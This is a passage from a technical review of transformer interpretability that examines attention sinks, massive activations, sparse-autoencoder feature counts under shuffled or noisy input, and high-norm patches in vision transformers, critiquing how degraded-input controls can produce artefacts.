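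Qwen models have no such marker, so the first word of the text serves as the sink. In Qwen-2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues varied only that word and examined the output of heads that attend to it from a later position. For two heads, the identity of the first word explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main axis of the output. This can be consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B points in almost the same direction for different inputs, because a share of variance does not indicate how large the variation is. But if one condition always opens with "the" and the other with a fragment of a non-word, the sink may pass this incidental difference on to every later position.

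### Function or by-product

Researchers disagree about whether networks need these extreme values or acquire them because of how they are built. Sun and colleagues make the most detailed case that the values are a by-product of design. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so lower is better. The last column gives the largest activation.

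| Design | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation after each block, input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
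| Training only on predictions with long context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Three of these designs nearly eliminate massive activations but keep the sinks. Training on long contexts produces few sinks but activations ten times as large as usual. Neither phenomenon therefore requires the other, and a model can lack either one without an increase in perplexity. Sun and colleagues attribute the usual overlap to normalising a block's input but not its output, which lets values grow without limit in the residual stream.

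*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reviews arguments that attention sinks and very large activations are useful. Sinks may stop the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike as they pass through many layers, and a mathematical proof shows that a network needs sinks for some tasks where it must act only when a trigger appears. In trained models, zeroing even the few largest activations makes performance collapse.

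Vemula also ran a new test of whether massive activations exist because one residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and final answer. If so, a separate channel for the answer should make them unnecessary. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with such a channel, and an outlier concentrated on the first token still appeared in that channel. In the larger model, the outlier unit was 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on writing to the channel raised this ratio to 4.69.

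Vemula takes this as evidence that the model relies on the feature, but the experiment allows a less interesting explanation. The answer channel receives its content from the scratchpad through a mapping that starts out as a plain copy. The scratchpad has an outlier in the same unit, with a ratio of 2.63, so the channel may simply inherit it. The standard model is also a poor reference because its ratio was only 1.01, so its outlier did not favour the first token. A version with normalised queries and keys had a ratio of 0.13 and predicted text about equally well, as one would expect if the outlier were a by-product.

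Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what existing networks need from what networks trained differently would need. Sun and colleagues show that a network trained another way could manage without massive activations, but not that existing networks can, and their own account gives the sink a function in existing networks. Shi and colleagues' method also suggests that existing models use their sinks. They masked some of the dimensions that feed the massive token into attention, which weakened the sinks without eliminating them, and Qwen3-4B's scores rose slightly, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on the knowledge test MMLU. They advise against removing sinks entirely. The by-product account therefore shouldn't reassure anyone comparing responses in an existing model, because later layers have learned to work with the sink whatever its origin.

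### Random tokens and repeated tokens

Gu and colleagues tested whether the sink depends on meaningful text. They first needed a measure. For each head they computed the average attention that the first token receives:

α₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ Aᵢ,₁

Here T is the number of tokens and Aᵢ,₁ is the attention weight from token i to the first token. A head counts as a sink head if α₁ is greater than 0.3, and the sink metric is the percentage of sink heads in the model. No principle fixes this threshold, so it was chosen by judgement. The comparisons use texts of the same length, such as 64 tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly over all available tokens, α₁ would be about 0.07 at this length, so the threshold is well above what position alone would produce.

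They then compared ordinary text with two kinds of meaningless input: a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a single random token repeated throughout.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

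Most sink heads remain when the input is random tokens, which have no word order or coherent meaning. The share of sink heads falls slightly in LLaMA2-7B and by 22 percentage points in Mistral-7B. Subject matter also makes hardly any difference across 17 domains spanning the contents of a standard training set. But when the input is a single repeated token, no head in the Mistral and LLaMA models passes the threshold for a sink.

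A count of heads above a threshold can miss large changes. Suppose a head gives the first token 90% of its attention in natural text and 80% in random text. The head counts as a sink both times, so the metric doesn't change, but the attention left for all other tokens has doubled from 10% to 20%. The figures for random tokens therefore show that sinks persist, but not that later layers receive the same mixture of information as they do with natural text.

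Ruscio and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with the table. When they replaced the BOS token of Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon token, no head gave the first position more than 5% of its attention on average. When they moved the BOS token to the ninth position, the sink largely moved with it, and at least one head gave that position 92%. They conclude that the sink is tied to a particular token rather than a position. But at least one head still gave the first position 59% after the move, which suggests that position matters too. The evidence that a random first token suppresses the sink is weak in Mistral-7B, where the published value is "below 0.40" with a random first token and 0.27 with the normal BOS token.

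The results may conflict because Gu and colleagues tested larger models, or because the teams built their inputs differently. Sun and colleagues' survey of whole vocabularies supports the view that nearly any first token can produce massive activations, but it did not measure attention. Until someone runs both tests on the same model, it is unwise to assume that the sink is unaffected when a degraded text lacks its usual BOS token.

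### Why repetition disperses the sink

Gu and colleagues prove that the sink must disappear when every token is the same, at least in models that use rotary position encoding, as LLaMA, Mistral and most current language models do. This encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which changes how strongly tokens attend to one another but does not change their values or the residual stream.

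Suppose a text consists of the token x repeated T times, with nothing in front. All positions start with the same vector, so in the first layer they all have the same value vector v. The attention output at position t is a weighted sum of these values:

Σᵢ Aₜ,ᵢ vᵢ = v Σᵢ Aₜ,ᵢ = v

The attention weights may differ across positions, but they add up to one, so the weighted average is always v. The feed-forward block maps equal inputs to equal outputs, so all positions leave the first layer with the same vector. The same argument applies to every later layer. The first position develops a massive activation because it can attend only to itself, and every other position ends up with the same vector.

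If all tokens have massive activations, none of them stands out. Rotary encoding can still make some attention scores higher than others, but if query and key norms are bounded, all scores lie between some −ξ and ξ. No attention weight can then exceed e^(2ξ)/T, which approaches zero as the number of tokens T grows. In a model with no position encoding, every available token would receive the same weight.

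GPT-2 is different because it adds a learned position vector to each token's initial vector. Identical tokens then start with different vectors, so the proof no longer applies, and 62% of GPT2-XL's heads remain sink heads. The same degraded text can therefore remove the sink in one network and only weaken it in another, depending on how the network encodes position.

### Norms that rise with repetition

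The proof requires a text containing only the repeated token, but in practice a BOS token or an instruction usually comes first. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studied this case to explain why models often fail when asked to keep repeating a word. As a word was repeated more times in LLaMA-2, the norm of the residual stream early in the network rose from an ordinary level towards that of the BOS token. In the middle layers, the repeated words drew about as much attention as a first token normally does.

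They divide the mechanism into two stages, which agree well with Sun and colleagues' account. The first attention layer marks the first token by moving it to a region of the vector space separate from all later tokens. In LLaMA-2, a single neuron (an intermediate value inside a feed-forward block) separates the two groups perfectly. In the next layer, another neuron responds to the mark and writes very large values into the residual stream.

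The marking fails when a token is repeated many times. In a text with k opening tokens followed by n copies of x, the last copy's attention is divided among k + n tokens. Since k is fixed and attention scores are bounded, the share that goes to the opening tokens shrinks towards zero as n grows. The attention output therefore approaches an average over identical copies of x, which is the same as the output for x alone. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's vector converges to that of a single x with nothing before it. To see how quickly this happens, they repeated "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" 500 times after a short opening, and the output of the first attention layer was clearly approaching its value for the word alone.

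To test the second stage, they found the neurons that contribute most to the BOS token's norm and set them to zero. In LLaMA-2, zeroing one neuron sharply reduced the norms of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens, and they report similar results for other models. The procedure partly guaranteed this result, because they classed a neuron as a sink neuron only if zeroing it lowered the norms of repeated tokens. But they chose the candidates using the BOS token alone, so the overlap is still good evidence that one mechanism produces the large norms in both cases.

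Zeroing a neuron may produce an abnormal vector that disrupts later layers. This usual concern matters less here because the experiment measured the norm that the neuron helps to create, not performance on a task many layers later. The neuron is also presumably close to zero for ordinary tokens.

### Which degraded texts disturb the sink

Random tokens and repeated tokens both lie far from normal text, but a repeated word removes the attention sink and random tokens do not. Surprisal would predict the opposite, since it is very high for random tokens and soon low for a repeated word, so losing the sink is not a general response to unusual input. The sink depends on whether the early layers can still distinguish the first token from the rest, which depends on how alike the tokens are.

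None of these studies tested the degradation ladder used in localisers, but the mechanism suggests that the first token of a scrambled sentence should remain distinct, because the tokens are varied. The same should hold for non-word lists, since their varied fragments resemble random tokens more than repeated ones. A list built from a few recurring syllables might come closer to repetition, though the language-model localiser's twelve-token inputs are far shorter than the runs that Yona and colleagues used.

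If the model puts a BOS token in front of the text, degrading the text cannot change that token's vector, because the token cannot attend to anything after it. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts, finding a standard deviation of exactly zero at every layer they measured. Any difference between conditions must therefore come from how strongly other tokens attend to the BOS token, or from massive activations elsewhere.

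Punctuation is more likely to cause trouble than word order. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations, so removing them from a control text also removes large norms. The risk is greatest if the researcher records only the final token and the sentences end in full stops but the controls do not.

### How averaging turns a sink into a difference

A constant massive activation can also produce an artefact if a researcher averages over token positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token has a norm of about 593 and the others about 42. If a text has T tokens including the first, the mean norm is

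(593 + 42(T − 1)) / T = 42 + 551/T

Suppose that a twelve-word sentence has 12 tokens and a list of twelve non-words has 24, because each non-word splits into two.

| Condition | Tokens | Sum of norms | Mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 12 | 593 + 11 × 42 = 1,055 | 88 |
| Non-words | 24 | 593 + 23 × 42 = 1,559 | 65 |

The response to non-words appears 26% weaker, although the network has processed every token in the same way. The entire difference arises because the first token makes up a twelfth of one text and a twenty-fourth of the other. Without the first position, both means would be 42. In the equation for a difference in response, this is an incidental effect of token count, not an effect of the missing level or of distance from the training data.

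The problem is worse for single units. A unit with a value of 500 at the first token and 1 everywhere else would average 42.6 over 12 tokens and 21.8 over 24, a drop of 49%. The value at the first token hardly varies from text to text, so if all texts in a condition have the same number of tokens, the averages hardly vary either. A localiser that ranks units by Welch's t would then give this unit a very large score and place it at or near the top of the supposed language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this problem because they recorded only the final token and cut all inputs to the same length.

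Repeated tokens would push the average in the opposite direction. In a model with rotary encoding and no BOS token, all 24 copies of a word have the norm of a first token. If that norm is again about 593, the repeated-word control would appear nine times as strong as the non-word list, whose mean norm is 65.

### Sinks in image generators

Text-to-image transformers also have sinks, but not always at the first token. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined three of these models in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*. Infinity-2B generates an image in causal order, from coarse to fine, and concentrates attention on its first token. FLUX.1 and Z-Image are diffusion models, which start from noise and repeatedly refine the entire image. All their tokens can attend to one another, and their sinks lie within the text, at the boundary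 between text and image, and at the corners of the image.

Li and colleagues compared short prompts with longer, denser ones. In each model, largely the same heads had sinks for both sets (correlations above 0.98). With the longer prompts, the share of heads whose strongest sink varied widely in position from prompt to prompt rose from 6.8% to 92.2% in FLUX.1 and from 2.7% to 49.4% in Z-Image, but barely changed in Infinity-2B. The two sets differed in length, meaning and complexity, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, and neither set was degraded.

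Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSGate*, come closer to testing distance from the training data. They trained diffusion models on captions with a fixed template, and the models came to use the template's heading marks and line breaks as sinks, which received more than 20 times the attention of an average token. With plain descriptions, which lack these marks, the models lose their usual sinks, and the image tokens attend less to the text in the early steps, when the overall composition takes shape. On a benchmark that measures how well images match their prompts, the standard model scored 78.6 with templated captions and 55.5 with plain descriptions.

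Unlike scrambled text, the plain descriptions are meaningful, so a loss of meaning cannot explain the changed attention. The drop in score is harder to interpret, because the templated captions are also more detailed. When Zhang and colleagues used gates to suppress the sinks, the score for plain descriptions rose only to 59.0, so the sinks do not account for most of the drop.

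## Extra features under shuffled words, shuffled patches and noise

Massive activations and attention sinks involve a few units and a few tokens, but degraded input could also change how a whole layer responds. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) report that when they shuffled the words of a text or the pieces of an image, more of what they call the model's concepts became active in the two transformers they tested. The logic of a localiser would instead lead one to expect a weaker response when structure is missing. The researchers counted these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, so their result depends on the training data of both.

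### How a sparse autoencoder counts features

Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation vector x by a weighted sum:

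x ≈ x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active (never less than zero), and b is a constant vector. In the standard design, an encoder computes each strength as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where wᵢ and cᵢ come from training. A feature is therefore active only if the projection wᵢ · x exceeds a fixed threshold, −cᵢ. Training minimises the loss

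ℒ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity and pushes most strengths to zero. L0 is the number of features with a strength above zero, usually averaged over token positions. In a common variant, the top-k autoencoder, only the k strongest features stay active, so the designer fixes L0 in advance. Suresh and colleagues used the penalty version, in which L0 can vary with the input.

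The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define as

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is the average over inputs. It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. L0 means little without it, since an autoencoder can usually reconstruct more accurately when more features are active.

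### Shuffled text

Suresh and colleagues trained an autoencoder on natural text for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Each autoencoder has 24,576 features for a residual stream of 768 units. They then cut texts into chunks of 1, 2, 6, 10 or 30 words and shuffled the chunks. Shuffling keeps the original vocabulary, unlike a list of non-words, so differences in token count should be small. The table gives the average L0 for five of the layers.

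| Layer | Intact | 30 words | 10 words | 6 words | 2 words | 1 word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 | 91.5 | 130.4 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 41.4 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

The largest absolute increase is at layer 9, where shuffling single words activates 81 extra features. Layer 11 increases more relative to the baseline, by a factor of 2.7. Layers 6 to 11 have more active features than for intact text at every level of shuffling, but the other six layers have slightly fewer when the shuffled chunks are six words or longer.

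Chunks of n words create one break every n words, so multiplying the increase at layer 9 by n gives a rough estimate of the extra activity per break. The result is 126 for two-word chunks, 144 for six, 127 for ten and 116 for thirty, so each break may disturb the words that follow by a similar amount. For single words the figure is only 81, perhaps because each disturbance runs into the next. The next word is unexpected at each break, so local surprise explains this pattern at least as easily as the loss of the text's overall meaning.

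### Shuffled images

The image model was CLIP ViT-B/32, which learned to match pictures with captions. The team trained autoencoders for it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then shuffled square tiles 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide. The largest increase was at layer 6 with the smallest tiles, where L0 rose from 966 to 1,004, a gain of 38 features or only 4%. No other layer gained more than eight features, and two early layers had very slightly fewer.

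These counts are hard to interpret as numbers of concepts. The residual stream has 768 units, so 768 independent directions are enough to write any of its vectors exactly, and an autoencoder with 966 active features is not sparse in the usual sense. The penalty weight λ at this layer was 0.00000001, so the loss barely penalised extra features. λ also ranged from 0.4 at layer 3 to less than a billionth at layer 11, which makes it risky to compare layers. The text autoencoders had the same settings in layers 1 to 11, so their peak in the later middle layers is better evidence.

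The model divides a 224-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of 32-pixel squares and turns each square into a token. None of the three tile sizes fits this grid, so if the team shuffled the images at 224 pixels, as the tile sizes suggest, shuffling also left many tokens with a seam between unrelated parts of the picture.

| Tile size | Tokens containing a seam | Extra features at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
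| 112 pixels | 13 of 49 | 7.8 |
| 56 pixels | 33 of 49 | 21.1 |
| 28 pixels | 49 of 49 | 38.0 |

The increase correlates about as well with the number of tokens that contain seams as with the loss of layout. Shuffling 32-pixel tiles would distinguish these two effects, because the tiles line up with the token grid and leave every token intact.

### Autoencoders trained on noise

In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues replaced the natural images in the autoencoder's training with 1.3 million images whose pixels were drawn at random from a normal distribution. They fed these images to CLIP and trained a new autoencoder on each layer's activations. If the activations had no structure related to real objects, the autoencoders' features should be meaningless.

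To find out what a feature stood for, the team ran 50,000 real photographs through CLIP and selected the 16 that activated the feature most. They embedded the labels of these 16 with CLIP's text encoder and counted the feature as pure if the average cosine similarity between the labels exceeded 0.75. Many features met this threshold. Layer 9 had features for bookshelves and snow-covered scenes, and layer 12 had features for elephants, cat faces and carved pumpkins. Features in early layers mostly captured textures and positions.

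In the steering test, the team added a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while CLIP processed photographs that did not normally activate that feature. The feature counted as steerable if all 32 photographs in a random batch then received its label. Far fewer features passed this test than the purity test, and most of those that passed were in early and middle layers.

These tests show that CLIP uses some directions found in noise to classify photographs, but not that it represents an elephant when it receives noise. The purity test evaluates a direction using only photographs, and CLIP arranges photographs by content, so a direction may pick out similar ones regardless of its source. A comparison with random directions would show how often this happens and how strict the 0.75 threshold is, since the labels of unrelated objects may also have fairly similar vectors.

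Evidence from other studies about random directions is mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested how well features of the image model DINOv2 matched categories in a hierarchy of word meanings, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 479 matched a category almost completely, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors. This result favours Suresh and colleagues, although the model and the test differed. In language models, however, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

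Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, obtained similar interpretability scores for autoencoders trained on Pythia models with trained and random weights, so readable features need not reflect anything a network has learned. In a close counterpart of the noise experiment, they gave a trained Pythia model random vectors in place of its word embeddings. The features that autoencoders learned from the resulting activations scored near chance for interpretability. Heap and colleagues judged these features on the noise itself, where a given word had a new random vector each time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently. Their result is therefore compatible with the findings for CLIP. Together, the two results suggest that features found in noise look meaningful when real photographs are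 used to interpret them.

### The measuring-instrument objection

Suresh and colleagues conclude that transformers impose familiar meanings on input that has none, and do so more as the input becomes less structured. They call this "conceptual wandering" and locate it mainly in the middle layers.

The rival explanation is that the extra features are an artefact of applying the autoencoder to unfamiliar activations. Training sets the autoencoder's thresholds so that few features are active for natural input, but nothing keeps the number low for other input. The thresholds are also so high that small changes in the activations can greatly change the count. At layer 9 of Pythia, 67.55 of 24,576 features are active for intact text, or 0.275%. If the projections wᵢ · x followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be about 2.78 standard deviations above the mean. If shuffled text increased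 the spread of the projections by 10%, the same threshold would be only 2.52 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.58% of features, or about 143, would exceed it. That is close to the measured 149, although the calculation doesn't involve concepts. Real projections are not exactly normal and the 10% is invented, but activation vectors that were 10% longer could have this effect if the autoencoder does not rescale its input.

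Correlations between features are another possible cause. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows with a toy model that an autoencoder allowed too few active features blends features that tend to occur together, and that it then reconstructs its input better than an autoencoder with the correct features. A blend reduces the number of active features needed as long as its parts occur together. Shuffling words separates the parts, and the autoencoder may then need additional features to correct the blend.

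Korznikov and colleagues give a more general reason not to equate features with concepts. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and tested four types of autoencoder. In the more realistic of their two settings, all four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An increase of 81 in L0 therefore means 81 more terms in a sum, each of which may or may not correspond to something the network represents.

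Even the direction of the change depends on what is counted. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, gave language models harder questions, more answer options, longer contexts, or contexts that contradicted what the models had learned. They measured what share of the squared length of the final layer's vector lies in its largest 10% of coordinates:

S = Σ(largest 10%) hᵢ² / Σ(all) hᵢ²

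This share rose with difficulty, so the vectors became more concentrated, or sparser. The inputs were well-formed and the effect was clearest in the last layer, so the result is compatible with shuffled text activating more features in earlier layers. But it rules out the simple claim that unfamiliar input spreads activity more widely.

### Which results favour which explanation

Both explanations fit the steady increase as the input becomes more degraded and the lack of an increase in Pythia's first three layers. Early layers depend mostly on individual words, which remain familiar after shuffling. Activations become unusual only after attention has combined words that do not belong together.

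The objection only partly applies to the noise-trained autoencoders, because they were trained on noise activations. Their results support the claim that noise produces variation along meaningful directions, though a comparison with random directions is still missing. They don't explain why L0 rises when an autoencoder trained on natural input receives shuffled input.

Suresh and colleagues also cite the disagreement between noise-trained autoencoders that started from different random weights. Two such autoencoders shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. The team takes the dip as further evidence of wandering in the middle layers. However, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained on the same ordinary text shared only 30% of their features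 in one layer of Llama 3 8B, so low agreement is normal for the method. Because the percentages come from different models and measures, the same layer-by-layer comparison is needed for CLIP autoencoders trained on photographs.

The study's link between active features and errors is also ambiguous. At layer 6 of CLIP, the number of active features predicted whether the model would mislabel a photograph, with a score of 64.8 where chance is 50. Wandering would produce such errors, but unusual photographs could also be harder both to label and to encode. In the language model Gemma 2B-IT, the team identified ten features associated with summaries that contained invented details, and set them to zero. The average unfaithfulness score of the 252 least faithful summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Because these summaries were chosen for their extreme scores, almost any intervention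 that changed them would probably have lowered the average. Setting ten other features to zero would have shown by how much. The articles being summarised were ordinary text, so the experiment does not address degraded input.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained top-k autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers, so the number of active features could not rise. Unfamiliar images nevertheless activated different features from familiar ones, and the features' descriptions matched the content of unfamiliar images less well. With corrupted photographs, such as noisy or blurred ones, the difference was clearer in intermediate layers than in the last. These results agree with Suresh and colleagues that features can be active without support from the input. One would also expect them from an autoencoder applied outside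 its training data.

### The measurement that would decide

Suresh and colleagues report explained variance only for natural input, where it is 0.99 at every layer of CLIP and between 0.70 and 0.92 in Pythia. They give no reconstruction error for shuffled text, shuffled images or the autoencoders trained on noise. Olson and colleagues show that such error can be measured on unfamiliar images. They used several image collections that differ from ImageNet and found that the error fell as more features were active.

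If shuffling the words lowered explained variance at layer 9 from 0.81 to, say, 0.50, the autoencoder would clearly be unsuitable for analysing shuffled text, and its L0 would be hard to interpret. If explained variance stayed stable, the result would be less informative, because the autoencoder might be maintaining its accuracy only by using more features.

A better test would be to train a second autoencoder of the same size on a mixture of intact and shuffled text, then compare L0 for the two kinds of text at equal explained variance. If the difference disappeared, the original increase came from the first autoencoder. If it remained, the activations from shuffled text would be harder to describe with few features. Heap and colleagues' noise experiment suggests that the second result is possible, because their autoencoders were trained on the noise activations and always used 32 features,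 yet often explained far less variance than those trained on activations from real text.

A difference that survived this test would still not prove that the model had imposed meanings, because activations without any structure also take many features to describe. Researchers would have to remove the extra features while the model processed shuffled text, and check whether its predictions changed more than after removing equally strong features chosen at random. They could also measure L0 on unfamiliar but coherent text, such as writing in a rare dialect. An increase there would suggest that distance from the training data raises L0, because the text's structure is intact.

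### A shuffled condition without a result

A study of Llama 3.1 8B might have provided a comparison without an autoencoder. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the residual stream through the model's 32 layers, measuring it twice per layer. Their methods include a condition in which they shuffled all the tokens of a text except the BOS token:

x′ = [t₀, t_π(1), t_π(2), …, t_π(n)]

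where t₀ is the BOS token and π is a random reordering of the others. But the February 2025 version of the paper reports no result for this condition. The "shuffle controls" in one of its figures are something else. The paper plots each unit's activation against its rate of change from layer to layer, and finds that the path makes 10.74 rotations on average. For the control, Fernando and Guitchounts randomised the order of the layers, which reduced the average to about zero. That control shows that the order of the layers matters and has no bearing on word order.

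The planned comparison keeps the BOS token in place and the number of tokens the same, so neither can cause a difference. However, the study analyses only the last token, and shuffling changes which token that is. Keeping the last token in place as well would remove this difference.

### When a lower rung gives the larger response

Whatever the cause of the extra features, they show that a response can grow as structure is removed. With L0 at layer 9 as the response R, the difference between intact and shuffled text is

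R(intact) − R(degraded) = 67.6 − 149.0 = −81.4

A localiser that keeps only positive differences, like the one used by AlKhamissi and colleagues, would discard a unit that behaved this way, perhaps mistakenly. Suppose a unit responds to word order with F = 5, but shuffled text also raises its activation because the text is strange, so that O = −6. The measured difference is −1, so the localiser rejects the unit even though it processes word order. A localiser that ranks units by the absolute size of the difference can make the opposite error and select units that respond only to strangeness.

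A stronger response to degraded input can reflect a component's normal function rather than an artefact. A component that detects errors or searches for an alternative reading of a sentence should be more active when the words are out of order. In that case F itself would be negative, as it may be for the brain's multiple-demand network.

Totals can also move in the opposite direction to individual features. Layer 9 might lose 30 features that depend on word order and gain 111 others, and L0 would rise by 81. A researcher looking for components that process word order could not identify the 30 from L0 alone. Listing which features turn on and off at each rung would identify them, though it would not explain why they changed.

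## High-norm patches and scrambled controls in image models

In a language model, the attention sink is usually the first token, and if that token is a fixed BOS marker, degrading the text can't change its vector. Many vision transformers also have attention sinks, but these are often image patches. Their location depends on what the image shows, so degrading the image could move, add or remove sinks.

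A vision transformer turns each square patch of an image into a token:

zᵢ = E pᵢ + eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the list of pixel values in patch i, E is a matrix of trained weights, and eᵢ is a position embedding, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Most models add a class token, which is not computed from any patch and whose final vector is used as a summary of the image. Attention in these models is not causal, so every token can attend to every other.

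### Where the high-norm patches lie

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) came across the large norms while investigating why LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs without labels, worked well with the image model DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. Maps of DINOv2's output contained isolated bright spots, which were patches with roughly ten times the usual norm. In the 40-layer version of DINOv2, most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150.

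The high-norm patches mostly lay in uniform background. Straight after the embedding step, before any attention layer, the patches that later acquired high norms were unusually similar to their four neighbours. Their norms diverged from the rest around layer 15, and this happened only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had such patches.

High-norm patches appear on ordinary photographs of the kind the model trained on, so they are not OOD artefacts. Vision researchers often call them artefacts because they spoil maps of the network's output.

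Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the patches contain. The classifiers identified a patch's grid position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a single high-norm token gave the right class 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token and 87.3% for the class token. The team thinks the network drops the content of patches it can do without and stores information about the whole image there instead.

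If the network uses these patches for storage, giving it separate storage should remove their high norms. Darcet and colleagues tested this by retraining three kinds of model with registers, which are extra learned tokens that carry no pixels and are discarded at the output. The high norms disappeared from the patches. One register was enough, though the team used four in most experiments. On one benchmark, LOST's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP.

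Registers move the sink but don't remove it, as Su and colleagues note in their survey. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also examined image models, and found that massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2 appeared on different patches in different images. In a DINOv2 model with registers, they always appeared in the same register. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a newer model, with 7 billion parameters, that still developed high-norm patches in sky and other plain areas when trained without registers.

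### Which models have them

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments on more models. They confirmed that high-norm patches favour redundant regions in DINOv2's largest version, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, but found that model size matters less than the original work suggested. The base version of OpenCLIP has at least as many of these patches as a much larger version.

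They also trained classifiers on single tokens to recognise ImageNet categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Whole-image summary | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 82.0 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

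For this test, a patch counted as high-norm if its norm was in the top 2% for its model. This cutoff selects patches even in DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, so the small difference in its row is a useful baseline. Swin and PVT process the image at several resolutions and follow a different pattern. In PVT-b2, high-norm patches are worse than ordinary ones for recognising the image, but a classifier can predict their position from them perfectly.

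Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish between high norm and high attention, two properties that the original work treated as the same thing. In DINOv2-L, some patches receive a great deal of attention from the class token without having a high norm, so a researcher who checks only norms could miss these attention sinks.

### The neurons and weights responsible

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traced the high norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons there had consistently large activations on the affected patches, and the next layer attended strongly to those patches.

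To test whether such neurons cause the high norms, Jiang and colleagues selected ten by their average activation on high-norm patches. For each neuron, they took its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch, and the team could arrange the high norms in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

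Moving the neurons' activations out of the image and onto an added blank token left OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs unchanged at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero instead reduced accuracy by about 20%. The network apparently needs a few high-norm tokens somewhere, but their location matters much less for the class token.

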